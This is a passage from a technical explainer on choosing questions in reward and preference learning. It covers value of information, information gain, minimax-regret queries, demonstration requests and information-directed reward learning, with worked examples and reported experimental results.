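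Lookahead takes a lot of computation because the possibilities multiply with each step. With 100 yes-or-no questions, a learner that looks one step ahead must find the best policy for 200 posteriors. Looking three steps ahead raises that number to 8 million. Boutilier did most of this work before the interview by training an approximate formula for the value of each question. On a 2002 desktop computer, training took more than three hours for a problem with only four outcomes, after which the program could choose each question in a few hundredths of a second. The approximation was crude enough that the program sometimes got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions.

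Krause and Guestrin (2014) show in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* that faster computers will not remove the difficulty in general. Even in a simple kind of model where ordinary probability calculations are easy, calculating the value of a given set of observations can be as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle. Choosing the best set is believed to be harder still. They found efficient exact methods for chains, in which each unknown depends directly only on its neighbours, but few preference problems have that structure.

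Most practical systems therefore look only one step ahead. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013) observe this of medical expert systems in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*. They propose using the statistical regularities of large samples to estimate the value of a long series of tests, without working through every sequence. The method is better suited to a patient who might have dozens of tests than to a person who will answer five questions.

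### Why learners often count bits instead

Information gain avoids some of these problems. Each of the two questions about the flatmates yields one bit about their habits, so a learner that chooses questions by information gain will ask both. The learner also doesn't have to find the best policy after every possible answer.

Another reason is that many uses of information gain have diminishing returns, meaning that an answer adds less when the learner already has many others. This holds for information about the reward function if people's errors on different questions are independent. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) cites a proof that, with diminishing returns, choosing one question at a time gives a set that achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best set of that size would. Value of information has no such guarantee because,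 as Krause and Guestrin explain, a learner may need several observations before it has reason to change its action, as with the flatmates' two answers, which are each worth 0 alone but 5 together.

However, the guarantee concerns bits, and the learner may be collecting bits about the neighbourhood. One compromise is to count only bits about which option is best. In the flat example, this selects the balcony question, but it ignores how much better the best option is. Suppose the balcony were worth 3.9 or 4.1 and the bathroom exactly 4. Asking about the balcony would still give a full bit about which flat is better, but would improve the choice by only 0.05 on average. With the flatmates, the compromise has the original problem again, because neither answer alone gives any information about whether they should share.

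In *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes*, Giordani, Even and colleagues tested a compromise of this kind in October 2026 on the choice between two standard drugs for Parkinson's disease, levodopa and dopamine agonists. The drugs affect symptoms differently, and doctors have no standard scale for weighing tremor against, say, memory loss. The learner shows a clinician two patient profiles, each with scores for 13 outcomes, and the clinician says which is better. The answers are used to estimate, for each kind of patient, the probability that the agonist's result would be preferable to levodopa's. If this probability is above one half, the patient should get the agonist. The learner picks the comparison expected to give the most information about these probabilities, averaged over the patients to be treated.

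They illustrate the difference with a treatment that always improves mobility, but improves pain relief in half of cases and worsens it by the same amount in the other half. A question about pain relief alone would help predict which result the clinician prefers in each case. But the answer's effects on the two predictions cancel, so it gives no information about the overall probability.

For the main test, they simulated 2,000 patients from the records of a real study, together with a clinician whose preferences they knew. They compared their method with random questions and with two other uses of information gain, one aimed at the clinician's whole utility function and one at the answers to individual comparisons between treated and untreated patients. Here an untreated patient means one on levodopa. All the methods started with the same 20 random comparisons and could ask up to 150 in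 total, and the experiment ran 15 times at each budget. After 80 comparisons, the mean squared errors in the estimated probabilities, in thousandths, were:

| What the learner seeks information about | Tiny difference between drugs | Mild | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random questions) | 2.9 | 10.6 | 24.3 |
| The whole utility function | 1.3 | 8.7 | 18.3 |
| Individual comparisons | 1.1 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
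| The probability that decides treatment | 1.3 | 2.4 | 1.3 |

With a mild difference between the drugs, the regret of the new method after 80 comparisons was 0.012, about a third of that for individual comparisons and a quarter of that for the whole utility function. With a tiny difference, the three informed methods tied. On a test set of 2,000 other comparisons, the three methods' accuracies in predicting the clinician's answers were within about 0.02 of one another after 80 or more questions, so a standard test of the preference model would not have shown the difference in the decisions.

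The simulated clinician made exactly the kind of errors that the learner assumed, and real clinicians also disagree with each other. The method still scores questions by how many bits of information they provide. If the probability for some patient is certain to be between 0.8 and 0.95, the patient should get the agonist wherever it falls in that range, but questions that would narrow the range still raise the score.

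### Whether language models ask only when they need to

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, tested whether language models can tell when an unknown preference matters. Let $p$ stand for any full set of preferences that fits what the person has said, and $\Gamma(p)$ for the actions that would then be acceptable. The model should act without asking if

$$\bigcap_p \Gamma(p)\neq\varnothing$$

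that is, if at least one action is acceptable whatever the missing preference turns out to be. If every case has an acceptable action but no action is acceptable in all of them, the model should ask. If the request is impossible to satisfy, it should propose the cheapest permitted change to the constraints. When the acceptable actions are the optimal ones, a shared action means that the value of information is zero. The rule contains no probabilities or costs, though, so it can call for a question whose answer would barely improve the decision.

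The test had 4,320 prompts about allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching people with partners. The prompts came in pairs with the same kind of uncertainty or constraint, but only one prompt in each pair required the model to intervene, by asking or by proposing a change. A model that always asks when something is missing would therefore get only one prompt in a pair right. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra made the right decision on 92.6 per cent of prompts and got both prompts right in 85.6 per cent of pairs. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on prompts where it should have acted without intervening. Anthropic's Claude-5-Sonnet made 551 errors, 468 of them on such prompts.

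Some of this came from how the prompts described the required answer. On half of the prompts, Li and colleagues first spelled out the fields and permitted decisions, then also asked for evidence, such as which actions would be acceptable under each remaining preference. The share of pairs that GPT-6-Astra got entirely right rose from 85.7 to 89.2 per cent with the first change and to 95.2 per cent with the second. Claude-5-Sonnet's share rose from 74.1 to 81.7 and then to 88.7 per cent. Once the prompt specified the answer in full, reminding the models that they could intervene improved results only slightly.

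## Choosing questions by the regret between possible behaviours

To calculate value of information, a learner needs a probability for every reward function it considers possible. Sometimes it has no good basis for these probabilities and has only limits on the rewards. For example, the person might rate the apple between 0 and 4 and the corn between 1 and 2. The learner can still calculate the most each policy could lose within those limits, choose the policy with the smallest such loss, and ask about whatever contributes most to that loss.

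### Questions from the worst case

Regan and Boutilier define the possible loss in three steps. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of reward functions within the limits, and $G_r(\pi)$ the return of policy $\pi$ if the true reward is $r$. The pairwise regret of $\pi$ against a rival $\pi'$ is the most that the person could lose if the system follows $\pi$ instead of $\pi'$. The maximum regret of $\pi$ is its largest pairwise regret against any rival. Minimax regret is the lowest maximum regret that any policy can achieve. In symbols,

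$$\mathrm{PMR}(\pi,\pi')=\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\,[G_r(\pi')-G_r(\pi)]$$

$$\mathrm{MR}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\,\mathrm{PMR}(\pi,\pi')\qquad\quad \mathrm{MMR}=\min_{\pi}\,\mathrm{MR}(\pi)$$

On the food grid, the apple route loses most if the apple is worth 0 and the corn 2, for a maximum regret of 2. The corn route loses most if the apple is worth 4 and the corn 1, for a maximum regret of 3. The robot should therefore take the apple route, and it can promise to lose no more than 2. (If it may choose at random, it does better still. By taking the apple route three times in five, it limits its expected loss to 1.2.)

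The robot can also use this calculation to choose its next question. The worst case consists of a rival policy, here the corn route, and a reward function under which the rival wins by 2. An answer about a food on neither route would not change this worst case. The strategy that did best in Regan and Boutilier's tests therefore weights the width of each interval by how often the current policy or the rival would visit the state. The apple's interval is 4 wide and the corn's is 1, so the robot asks whether the apple is worth at least 2. If the answer is yes, the apple route can no longer lose and the robot can stop asking, although it still knows neither rating exactly. If the answer is no, the apple route could still lose by 2 but the corn route could lose by only 1, so the robot switches to the corn.

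This weighting is rough. If the cherry's interval were 6 wide, the robot would ask about the cherry first because both routes collect it, even though its value cancels out when the routes are compared. Weighting each width by the difference between the two visitation frequencies would avoid this mistake.

### Two paths that do badly under each other's weights

The worst case always involves two policies, and a person may find it easier to compare them than to put a number on an apple. Wilde and colleagues use such pairs as the questions. They assume that a path's cost is a weighted sum of features, such as travel time and distance from other cars, and that only the person knows the weights. Their method has five steps:

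1. Sample a few hundred sets of weights from the possible range.
2. Plan the best path for each set.
3. Score every pair of paths by how badly each does under the other's weights, discounted by how plausible both sets of weights are.
4. Show the person the pair with the highest score and ask which path is better.
5. Update the probabilities and score the pairs again. When the questions run out, plan a path for the average of the weights under the final probabilities.

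If $P$ is the best path for weights $w_P$ and $Q$ is the best path for $w_Q$, the score is

$$\Pr(w_P)\,\Pr(w_Q)\left[\frac{c(P,w_Q)}{c(Q,w_Q)}+\frac{c(Q,w_P)}{c(P,w_P)}\right]$$

where $c(P,w)$ is the cost of path $P$ under weights $w$. Suppose a delivery robot has three paths through a factory, and the person may count each metre through a busy work area as equivalent to 0, 1 or 3 extra minutes. The total costs are then:

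| Path | Minutes | Metres through the area | Cost at 0 per metre | Cost at 1 | Cost at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Slight detour | 12 | 5 | 12 | 17 | 27 |
| Long detour | 21 | 0 | 21 | 21 | 21 |

Each path is best for one of the three tastes. For someone who counts a metre as 3 minutes, the direct path has 40/21 = 1.9 times the cost of their best path. For someone who doesn't mind the work area, the long detour has 2.1 times the cost of their best path. Before discounting, the pair made up of the direct path and the long detour scores 4.0, compared with 2.5 for the two detours and 2.4 for the direct path and the slight detour. With all three tastes equally likely, the robot starts with the direct path and the long detour.

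Wilde and colleagues' model assumes that people choose the path they prefer 85 per cent of the time, however slight the preference. If the person picks the direct path, the probabilities of the three tastes therefore become 46, 46 and 8 per cent. The direct path and the long detour now score only 0.15, because one of the tastes behind that pair has become unlikely. The direct path and the slight detour score 0.50, so the robot asks about that pair next.

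Questions chosen this way are often easy to answer, because for at least some tastes one path is much worse than the other. But someone who counts a metre as 1 minute would find the first question hard, because the two paths would count as 20 and 21 minutes, and would have preferred the slight detour to either. Under the 85 per cent rule, that person's near-guess counts as much as a confident answer.

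### How the method did in simulation

Wilde and colleagues compared choosing questions by maximum regret with choosing them to gain information about the weights. They ran three tasks 200 times each, with 10 questions per run and simulated users who were more likely to err when two paths had similar values. Their main measure was path error, the fraction by which the learned path is worse than the best one for that user. They preferred it to error in the weights, partly because it better predicted how the car would drive in new traffic situations.

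In the first task, called Driver, an autonomous car shares a three-lane road with another vehicle, and four features describe the car's path. Maximum regret had a lower path error than information gain between the second and eighth questions, but information gain did slightly better on the last two. Overall, the two methods performed about equally well, even though information gain learned more accurate weights.

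Extended Driver adds features such as acceleration and minimum speed. Here information gain started better than maximum regret but made little progress after the sixth question. It finished with a median path error of about 0.05 and an upper quartile as high as 0.2. With maximum regret, the mean and median errors were both close to zero by the eighth question.

The gap was widest in Mobile, where a robot crosses a building with 18 areas that the user wants it to seek or avoid. After five questions, maximum regret had found the best path in nearly all runs, although a few failures kept its mean error at about 0.05. After eight questions, information gain had a median error of zero, but its mean error was still about 0.15. The two methods learned the 19 weights equally poorly, so maximum regret usually found the best path despite an inaccurate reward function.

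Maximum regret's questions were also easier for the simulated users than information gain's in two of the tasks. The probability that users would pick the path they truly preferred averaged 0.94 for maximum regret and 0.84 for information gain in Driver, and 0.96 and 0.92 in Extended Driver. In Mobile it was 0.99 for both. Maximum regret doesn't aim for easy questions, so this benefit is a side effect.

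A later test gives maximum regret less of an advantage. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, let users answer with a slider that shows how strongly they prefer one path. They tested it on a driving task with 10 features, in 284 runs of 20 questions, against answers limited to "A", "B" and "about equal". Their measures were alignment, which is 1 if the learned weights point in exactly the right direction, and the share of the best possible reward that the learned path collects:

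| How the learner chose questions | Alignment, three answers | Alignment, slider | Share of reward, three answers | Share of reward, slider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.77 | 0.86 | 97% | 100% |
| Maximum regret | 0.67 | 0.76 | 97% | 100% |
| Random | 0.64 | 0.75 | 94% | 97% |

Information gain again learned the weights better, but neither method produced better driving. Random questions came within three percentage points, so the choice of questions could make little difference in this task. Both methods chose from the same 200 paths, each best for some set of weights, whereas in the earlier driving tasks information gain chose from random paths. That probably doesn't explain the difference in results, because information gain did no differently in the earlier study when it used optimal paths.

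These experiments have not yet shown that choosing questions by maximum regret helps real people. In the slider study, 32 participants trained a robot to serve drinks, but they answered only random questions and questions chosen by information gain.

### Asking an expert to demonstrate

A learner can also place an expert in a chosen situation and watch what they do. Bajgar and colleagues studied how to choose it. They assume the expert makes mistakes but picks better actions more often. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The expert then picks $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to more than two actions.

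In 2023, Kweon, Hwang and Park proposed a score for requesting demonstrations where the learner is least able to predict the expert's action. The score adds up the entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits, of the expert's predicted actions along the path. Bajgar and colleagues show that choosing demonstrations this way can stop a learner from learning anything.

One of Bajgar and colleagues' gridworlds has a "jail", a square that the robot can never leave. All five actions (staying put or moving in one of four directions) have the same effect there, so the expert picks each one a fifth of the time. The entropy of the expert's choice is $\log_2 5$, or 2.3 bits, the highest possible value. A demonstration from the jail reveals nothing about the reward and leaves the entropy unchanged, so the learner keeps asking for demonstrations from the jail indefinitely. It learned nothing useful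 in any of the 16 runs.

Information gain avoids the trap because it subtracts the unpredictability that would remain if the learner already knew the reward:

$$I(A;r)=H(A)-\mathbb{E}_r\big[H(A\mid r)\big]$$

Here $A$ is the expert's action and $H$ is entropy. In the jail, both terms are 2.3 bits, so the difference is zero. In another square, the expert will almost certainly turn left or almost certainly turn right, depending on the reward, and the learner thinks both equally likely. The action entropy there is only about 1 bit, but the information gain is nearly as large. Action entropy therefore ranks the jail above this square, while information gain ranks it below. Bajgar and colleagues call the method Reward-EIG, for expected information gain, when the information is about the whole reward function. It found an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in every run.

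### Information about where the policy goes wrong

Reward-EIG still uses demonstrations to learn details that cannot change the policy. One alternative is to seek information about the policy's regret, but this can overlook useful demonstrations. Suppose a robot has three actions. One is known to return 0. Of the other two, one returns 50 and the other −100, but the robot doesn't know which is which. These risky actions return −25 on average, so the robot takes the safe one, and its regret is 50 in either case. Because the regret is already known, a demonstration would give no information about it, even though it would probably reveal how to gain 50.

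Bajgar and colleagues fix this by comparing the current policy $\pi$ with each alternative action separately:

$$\ell(s,a)=\max\{0,\;Q(s,a)-Q(s,\pi(s))\}$$

In the example, the loss relative to either risky action is equally likely to be 50 or 0, so there is something to learn. The paper classes the current action as correct relative to the alternative if $\ell(s,a)=0$, approximately correct if the loss is positive but below $\epsilon(1-\gamma)$, and not correct otherwise. Its main method, PAC-EIG, requests the demonstration expected to give the most information about these categories across all states and actions.

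PAC stands for probably approximately correct. A policy meets this standard if its regret is below a tolerance $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The threshold for a single action includes the factor $1-\gamma$ because small losses add up. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, losses of less than 0.01 at every step add up to less than 0.01 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.1.

The categories let a learner drop a comparison once it is sure that the current action is at least as good as the alternative. Giordani and colleagues' method has no such cut-off. However, PAC-EIG treats a loss just above the threshold the same as a disastrous one.

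Bajgar and colleagues proved that the learner cannot get stuck before it meets the standard. If no policy meets it yet, there must be some state where the current policy has a real chance of being seriously wrong. During learning, the policy takes whichever action is most likely to be optimal, so it also has a real chance of being right. The expert would behave differently in the two cases, so a demonstration there must yield at least a certain minimum of information. The learner's initial uncertainty about the categories is finite, and it must run out. The expected number of demonstrations is at most

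$$\frac{4\ln 3\;|\mathcal{A}|^3\,(|\mathcal{A}|-1)^4\,|\mathcal{S}|^2}{\delta\,\big(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\big)^2}$$

where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states and $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of actions.

The bound is far too loose for planning a real interview. For a grid with 100 states, 5 actions, $\beta=4$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\epsilon=\delta=0.1$, the bound is about nine trillion demonstrations. In Bajgar and colleagues' experiment with these values, a variant of PAC-EIG met the standard after about 50 queries, each for a single action. The guarantee also relies on the learner's own probabilities, so it may fail if the learner starts with the wrong reward functions or the wrong $\beta$.

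The variant multiplies each loss by how often the policy is expected to visit the state. This weighting was essential on the 100-state grid, where the robot always started from one of two squares and large parts of the grid hardly mattered. The weighted variant brought regret to zero, while plain PAC-EIG did no better than Reward-EIG or an earlier method that chooses questions where the policy's regret could plausibly be largest. On a grid of 64 squares where the robot could start anywhere, Reward-EIG and the regret-based scores performed about equally well, both at learning the reward and at reducing regret. When the robot might have to act from any square, most of the reward is relevant to some decision, so a learner that focuses on decisions can ignore little of it.

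### Expected or worst-case regret

A designer who trusts their probabilities can choose questions by expected regret instead of worst-case regret. Jamieson, How and Girdhar (2020), in *Active Reward Learning for Co-Robotic Vision Based Exploration in Bandwidth Limited Environments*, did this for robots that explore places such as the deep sea, where a robot takes far more photographs than it can send. The robot can send its operator one photograph at a time and ask whether it is interesting. For each photograph, the robot updates its reward model as if the operator had said yes, plans a new route, and calculates how much better this is than the current route. It does the same for a no, then averages the two results, weighted by their probabilities. Jamieson and colleagues call this a regret criterion, and it is equivalent to value of information applied to the choice of route.

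In simulations on artificial maps and on a map of a real coral reef, this robot collected at least as much reward as robots that used random, evenly spaced or information-gain questions, and in some settings up to 17 per cent more than the next best. The gains were small when the robot could send almost every photograph, or so few that it barely learned anything before the mission ended. Information-gain questions produced a more accurate map of what the operator found interesting, but the robot using them collected less reward.

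Expected and worst-case regret can favour different questions. Suppose the answer to one question would prevent a loss of 50 that has a 1 per cent chance of occurring, and the answer to another would prevent a loss of 4 that has a 50 per cent chance. The expected reductions in loss are 0.5 and 2, so a learner that uses expected regret would ask the second question. A learner that uses worst-case regret would ask the first, even if the chance of the larger loss were one in a million. This makes sense if the probabilities are guesses or a loss of 50 would be intolerable, but otherwise the second question is the better choice.

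Wilde and colleagues' score lies between the two, because it discounts regret by probability but then uses only the single worst pair. It also uses the probability of each sampled set of weights, not of the resulting path, so if 150 of 200 equally likely samples lead to the same path, that path counts no more than one that is best for only one sample.

In some problems the choice hardly affects which policy is best. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) studies planning when several models of a problem are possible. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.) In a machine-maintenance problem with 18 possible combinations of costs, a policy planned for the average costs had a maximum regret only 4 to 8 per cent above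 the lowest possible. But in a taxi problem where the passengers' reliability was uncertain, a policy planned for the average model had a maximum regret of 35.4, when 12.5 was achievable.

### Ratios or differences

Wilde and colleagues measured regret as a ratio in 2020 and as a difference in 2021. Suppose one path takes 20 minutes when the best takes 10, and another takes 200 when the best takes 190. The difference is 10 minutes in both cases, but the ratios are 2 and about 1.05. A ratio suits someone who cares about proportional losses, while a difference is better for someone who values every minute equally.

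The two measures also respond differently to rescaling the reward, which doesn't change the ranking of policies. Multiplying the reward by 10 leaves a ratio unchanged but multiplies a difference by 10. A learner that uses differences must therefore put its sampled reward functions on a common scale, for instance by giving every weight vector the same length. Otherwise it will choose questions about the samples with the largest numbers.

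Adding a constant to the cost of every path has the opposite effect. If 90 minutes of loading time count towards both paths, the difference between 20 and 10 minutes is still 10, but the ratio falls from 2 to 1.1. A ratio also becomes meaningless if the best cost is zero or negative. Two identical paths have a ratio of 1 in each direction, so the cost formula gives them a score of 2 before discounting. Subtracting 1 from each ratio would reduce that score to zero. For the driving tasks, which used rewards instead of costs, Wilde and colleagues changed the formula so that identical paths score zero.

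### The price of planning for every reward

All these methods require predicting how the system would behave under reward functions that may turn out to be false, so the learner must solve a planning problem for each reward function it samples. A learner that instead seeks information about the weights can compare random paths without knowing whether any of them is best for anyone.

Maximum regret keeps the computation manageable because the learner does the planning in advance. With 200 sampled sets of weights, the learner solves 200 planning problems and can then score all 40,000 ordered pairs by multiplying features by weights. Wilde and colleagues found that maximum regret took less computation than information gain because it doesn't require considering each possible answer. Jamieson and colleagues' robot has to plan again for both possible labels of every photograph it might send. Bajgar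 and colleagues draw a new sample of reward functions after every demonstration, which took from 5 seconds to about 5 minutes on a single processor thread. Scoring the possible queries then took almost no time.

Exact minimax regret is harder to compute because the set of possible rewards is usually infinite. Regan and Boutilier's *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* speeds up the calculation by considering only policies that would be optimal for some possible reward. There are usually too many of these policies as well. Their later *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* keeps a smaller set, dropping and adding policies as the person answers questions.

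Lutz and colleagues proved that finding a single fixed policy with the lowest maximum regret is NP-hard even with a finite list of possible models, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. Their proof uses models that differ in the effects of actions, whereas a preference learner is usually unsure only about the reward. On the maintenance problem, where only the costs varied, their program found the best policy for 501 states and 18 cost combinations in 9 seconds on a laptop. On a rescue problem with 100 states and 20 possible models, it hadn't proved its answer optimal after 5 minutes. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) proves that choosing questions to minimise worst-case regret is also NP-hard in general when the system must recommend one of a fixed list of options.

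Sampling avoids these exact calculations but loses the guarantee. A maximum over 200 sampled rewards can miss a worse case between them, and the learner only shows the person paths that are best for at least one sample. The gaps between samples grow quickly with the number of features, since 200 samples cover the possible values of 4 weights far better than those of 19. The planning also applies to only one task, so Wilde and colleagues had to prepare a separate set of paths for each of the three pairs of start and goal locations in Mobile.

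## Selecting queries that separate plausibly optimal policies

Maximum regret picks two policies and asks the person to compare them directly. Lindner and colleagues also start from a pair of policies, but they let the question take any form, so a robot choosing between two routes can ask about a single food that only one of them collects. Their method, information-directed reward learning (IDRL), repeats four steps:

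1. Draw a reward function at random from the posterior and compute the best policy for it. Do this several times to get a set of candidate policies.
2. Find the two candidates whose difference in return is most uncertain.
3. Ask the question expected to give the most information about that difference.
4. Update the posterior, and draw new candidates if there is time.

When the questions run out, the system follows the best policy for the average reward under the posterior.

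Drawing candidates in this way is called Thompson sampling, after William Thompson, who published the idea in 1933. A policy's share of the draws roughly matches its probability of being optimal. If there is a 70 per cent chance that the apple route is best, about seven draws in ten will lead to it.

In symbols, the second and third steps are

$$(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\arg\max_{\pi,\pi'}\,H\big[G(\pi)-G(\pi')\big]\qquad\quad q^*=\arg\max_q\,I\big(G(\pi_1)-G(\pi_2);\,y_q\big)$$

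where $H$ is entropy, $I$ is information gain and $y_q$ is the answer to query $q$. The method therefore looks for questions about the places where the two policies part. A score based on regret alone can miss those places. Bajgar and colleagues point out that when a policy has high regret from some starting state, the bad choice may come much later, and a demonstration there would be more informative than one at the start.

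### Why the target is a difference in return

A learner could instead ask the question that would give the most information about which policy is optimal. Lindner and colleagues give two reasons against this. The learner would need a probability for every possible policy, and a robot with a choice of four moves in each of 100 squares has about $10^{60}$ policies. Knowing which policy is best also doesn't show how much worse the others are, as with the two flats whose values were almost equal.

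Suppose a robot must bring someone a snack and a drink, with two options for each. It has no information about which snack or drink the person prefers. The values of the two snacks typically differ by about 10, and those of the two drinks by about 0.02. An exact answer about either the snack or the drink gives one bit of information about the best policy, so a learner that chooses questions to identify that policy has no reason to ask about the snack first. IDRL asks about the snack because it accounts for almost all the uncertainty about the difference in return between policies.

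This works because the entropy of a continuous quantity increases with its spread. The advantage can disappear when there are only a few possible reward functions. A difference of either 10 or −10 has one bit of entropy, and so does a difference of either 0.01 or −0.01.

Learning the two returns separately is not the aim either, which is why IDRL has no use for a rating of the cherry.

### Working out which food to ask about

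The calculation is simplest when the reward model is a Gaussian process, in which the learner's beliefs about the rewards of any group of states follow a joint normal distribution. A difference in return is a weighted sum of rewards, so it is also normally distributed. Its entropy, $\tfrac12\log_2(2\pi e\,\sigma^2)$ bits, depends only on its variance $\sigma^2$. The learner therefore picks the pair of candidates whose difference has the largest variance, then the question that would reduce that variance the most.

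Let $d$ be the list of differences in visitation frequency between the two policies and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the rewards. Suppose a question asks for a weighted sum of rewards with weights $c$, and the answer has random error with variance $\sigma_n^2$. The variance of the difference is $d^{\top}\Sigma d$ before the answer, and afterwards it is

$$d^{\top}\Sigma d-\frac{(d^{\top}\Sigma c)^2}{c^{\top}\Sigma c+\sigma_n^2}$$

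Because this formula does not include the answer, the learner can score a question without working through the possible answers or planning again for each one.

On the food grid, suppose the robot's beliefs about the four foods are independent, with variances of 9 for the cherry, 9 for the pear, 4 for the apple and 1 for the corn. Ratings have an error variance of 1. The difference in value between the two routes is the apple's value minus the corn's, so its variance is 4 + 1 = 5. A rating for the apple would reduce this variance by 4²/(4 + 1) = 3.2, and a rating for the corn would reduce it by 1²/(1 + 1) = 0.5.

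| Food rated | Information about the whole reward | Variance of the difference afterwards | Information about the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry | 1.66 bits | 5 | 0 |
| Pear | 1.66 bits | 5 | 0 |
| Apple | 1.16 bits | 1.8 | 0.74 bits |
| Corn | 0.50 bits | 4.5 | 0.08 bits |

IDRL asks about the apple and then the corn, which reduces the variance to 1.3. A whole-reward learner asks about the cherry and the pear first and needs four questions to reach the same variance. If the robot could ask how much more the person likes the apple than the corn, with the same error variance, a single answer would reduce the variance to 0.83.

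People usually pick the option they prefer without saying by how much. To keep the formula, Lindner and colleagues count a choice of $A$ over $B$ as +1 and the reverse as −1. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the person picks $A$ with probability $(1+r(A)-r(B))/2$. The average answer then equals the difference in reward, and the learner treats deviations from it as normally distributed errors. This approximation differs from the Bradley-Terry model.

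### What the candidate set has to get right

The formula does not account for which policy looks better or by how much. Suppose one pair of routes has an expected difference of 10 with a standard deviation of 3, and another pair has an expected difference of 0 with a standard deviation of 2. The first pair has the larger variance, but learning its exact difference would improve the choice between the two routes by less than 0.001 on average, compared with 0.8 for the second pair.

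Thompson sampling usually excludes such pairs. With an expected difference of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, the route with the lower expected value is better in only about one draw in 2,300, so it seldom becomes a candidate. On the food grid, suppose the robot initially expects the apple and the corn to be worth the same, and the person then rates the apple 5 points higher than expected. The estimated difference becomes 4, with a standard deviation of 1.3, and the corn route is now best in about one draw in 700. Five draws will almost certainly all give the apple route, leaving the robot no pair to ask about.

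The draws can also miss a plausibly optimal policy. Lindner and colleagues draw five candidate policies at a time in most of their Gaussian-process experiments. A policy with a 10 per cent chance of being optimal is missing from five draws 59 per cent of the time, and a learner that never redraws may ask all its questions about the wrong pair. If the learner redraws after every answer and the policy's chance of being optimal stays the same, the probability that the policy has never been drawn falls to 0.5 per cent after ten rounds.

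Lindner and colleagues tested this by varying how often they updated the candidates. A simulated robot had to move along a corridor of 13 cells and stop at a goal, and a simulated expert rated short clips of movement. One version used a jointed swimming robot and the other a four-legged "ant". The table shows regret after 20 ratings:

| How the learner chose clips | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
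| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Expected improvement | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| IDRL, candidates updated once | 7.6 | 12 |
| IDRL, updated twice | 5.1 | 8 |
| IDRL, updated 4 times | 2.8 | 5 |
| IDRL, updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Computing the set of candidates only once, at the beginning, gave less than half the full improvement over random questions for the swimmer and about a quarter for the ant. At first, IDRL's questions were about clips near the starting position. As the reward model improved and the learned policy began to move, the questions shifted along the corridor with it. The other methods spread their questions over the whole corridor throughout.

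Updating after every rating took about 40 hours per experiment. Updating once took about 20 hours for the swimmer and 10 for the ant, while the other methods needed only 2 or 3. For the swimmer, four updates were nearly as good as 20, so a designer can save some of this time by updating less often. For the ant, four updates left more than twice as much regret as 20.

### Better policies from less accurate rewards

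Three small environments show why knowing the reward more accurately doesn't always help. The first is a chain of 20 states. In the first ten, both available actions move the robot right, so nothing it learns about those states' rewards can affect what it does there. The second has a fork where one branch is worth 0.8 everywhere and the other has a lower average but contains a state worth more than 0.8. The robot moves at random once it enters a branch, so a learner needs to compare the branches' averages rather than look for the best single state. The third is a 10-by-10 grid with 20 objects of ten types, where randomly placed walls can put some objects out of reach.

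Over 30 runs in each environment, IDRL found better policies with fewer questions than competing methods, whether the questions called for ratings or comparisons. Its reward estimates, averaged over all states, were usually less accurate than theirs. The remaining errors did not affect the policy, though they could matter in another environment.

In the driving simulator that Wilde and colleagues also used, IDRL still did best, but its advantage was much smaller, with information gain about the reward close behind. The questions compared policies from a fixed set of 200, each optimal for a different set of reward weights. Maximum regret did worse than Wilde and colleagues had reported. Lindner and colleagues could not find out why, because the original code was not public and their version used a different reward model and measured regret as a difference instead of a ratio. The two studies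 therefore don't settle which of the two methods is better.

### A version for neural networks

Larger problems usually need a neural network to represent the reward, and computing exact probabilities over all its weights is infeasible. Lindner and colleagues train a network on comparisons using the Bradley-Terry model, then fix every layer except the last, which computes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers produce. They use a Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior over the last layer's weights with a normal distribution centred on the fitted values. Its spread depends on how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from those values. The variance calculation then works as before, but it leaves out any uncertainty about whether the network has learned the right features.

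Training a new policy for every draw would take too long, so the method keeps three candidate policies and periodically trains them further on newly drawn rewards. It finds possible questions by running these candidates and the current best policy, then pairing clips from those runs.

Lindner and colleagues tested this version on eight standard control tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In each task, the learner received 1,400 simulated comparisons, and each method ran five times. Averaged over the tasks, IDRL learned good policies faster than methods that chose questions at random or by information gain about the reward. IDRL was clearly better on Hopper, where a one-legged robot hops forward, and about equal to the others on Walker2d, which has two legs. It did worse than random questions on a few tasks, including HalfCheetah, where a two-legged robot runs. Lindner and colleagues had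 tuned the settings on HalfCheetah, including how often IDRL updated its candidates, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain that result.

The source of the clips also affected the results. The other methods had no candidate policies to generate clips, so they chose from a smaller pool. When Lindner and colleagues restricted IDRL to clips from its current best policy, it usually did worse, but it did better on the swimming task. They suspect that differences in the available questions caused much of the variation. IDRL also had to train three extra policies, and each run took about 80 hours on a single graphics processor, compared with 20 for the other methods.

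### How far an answer would move the policy

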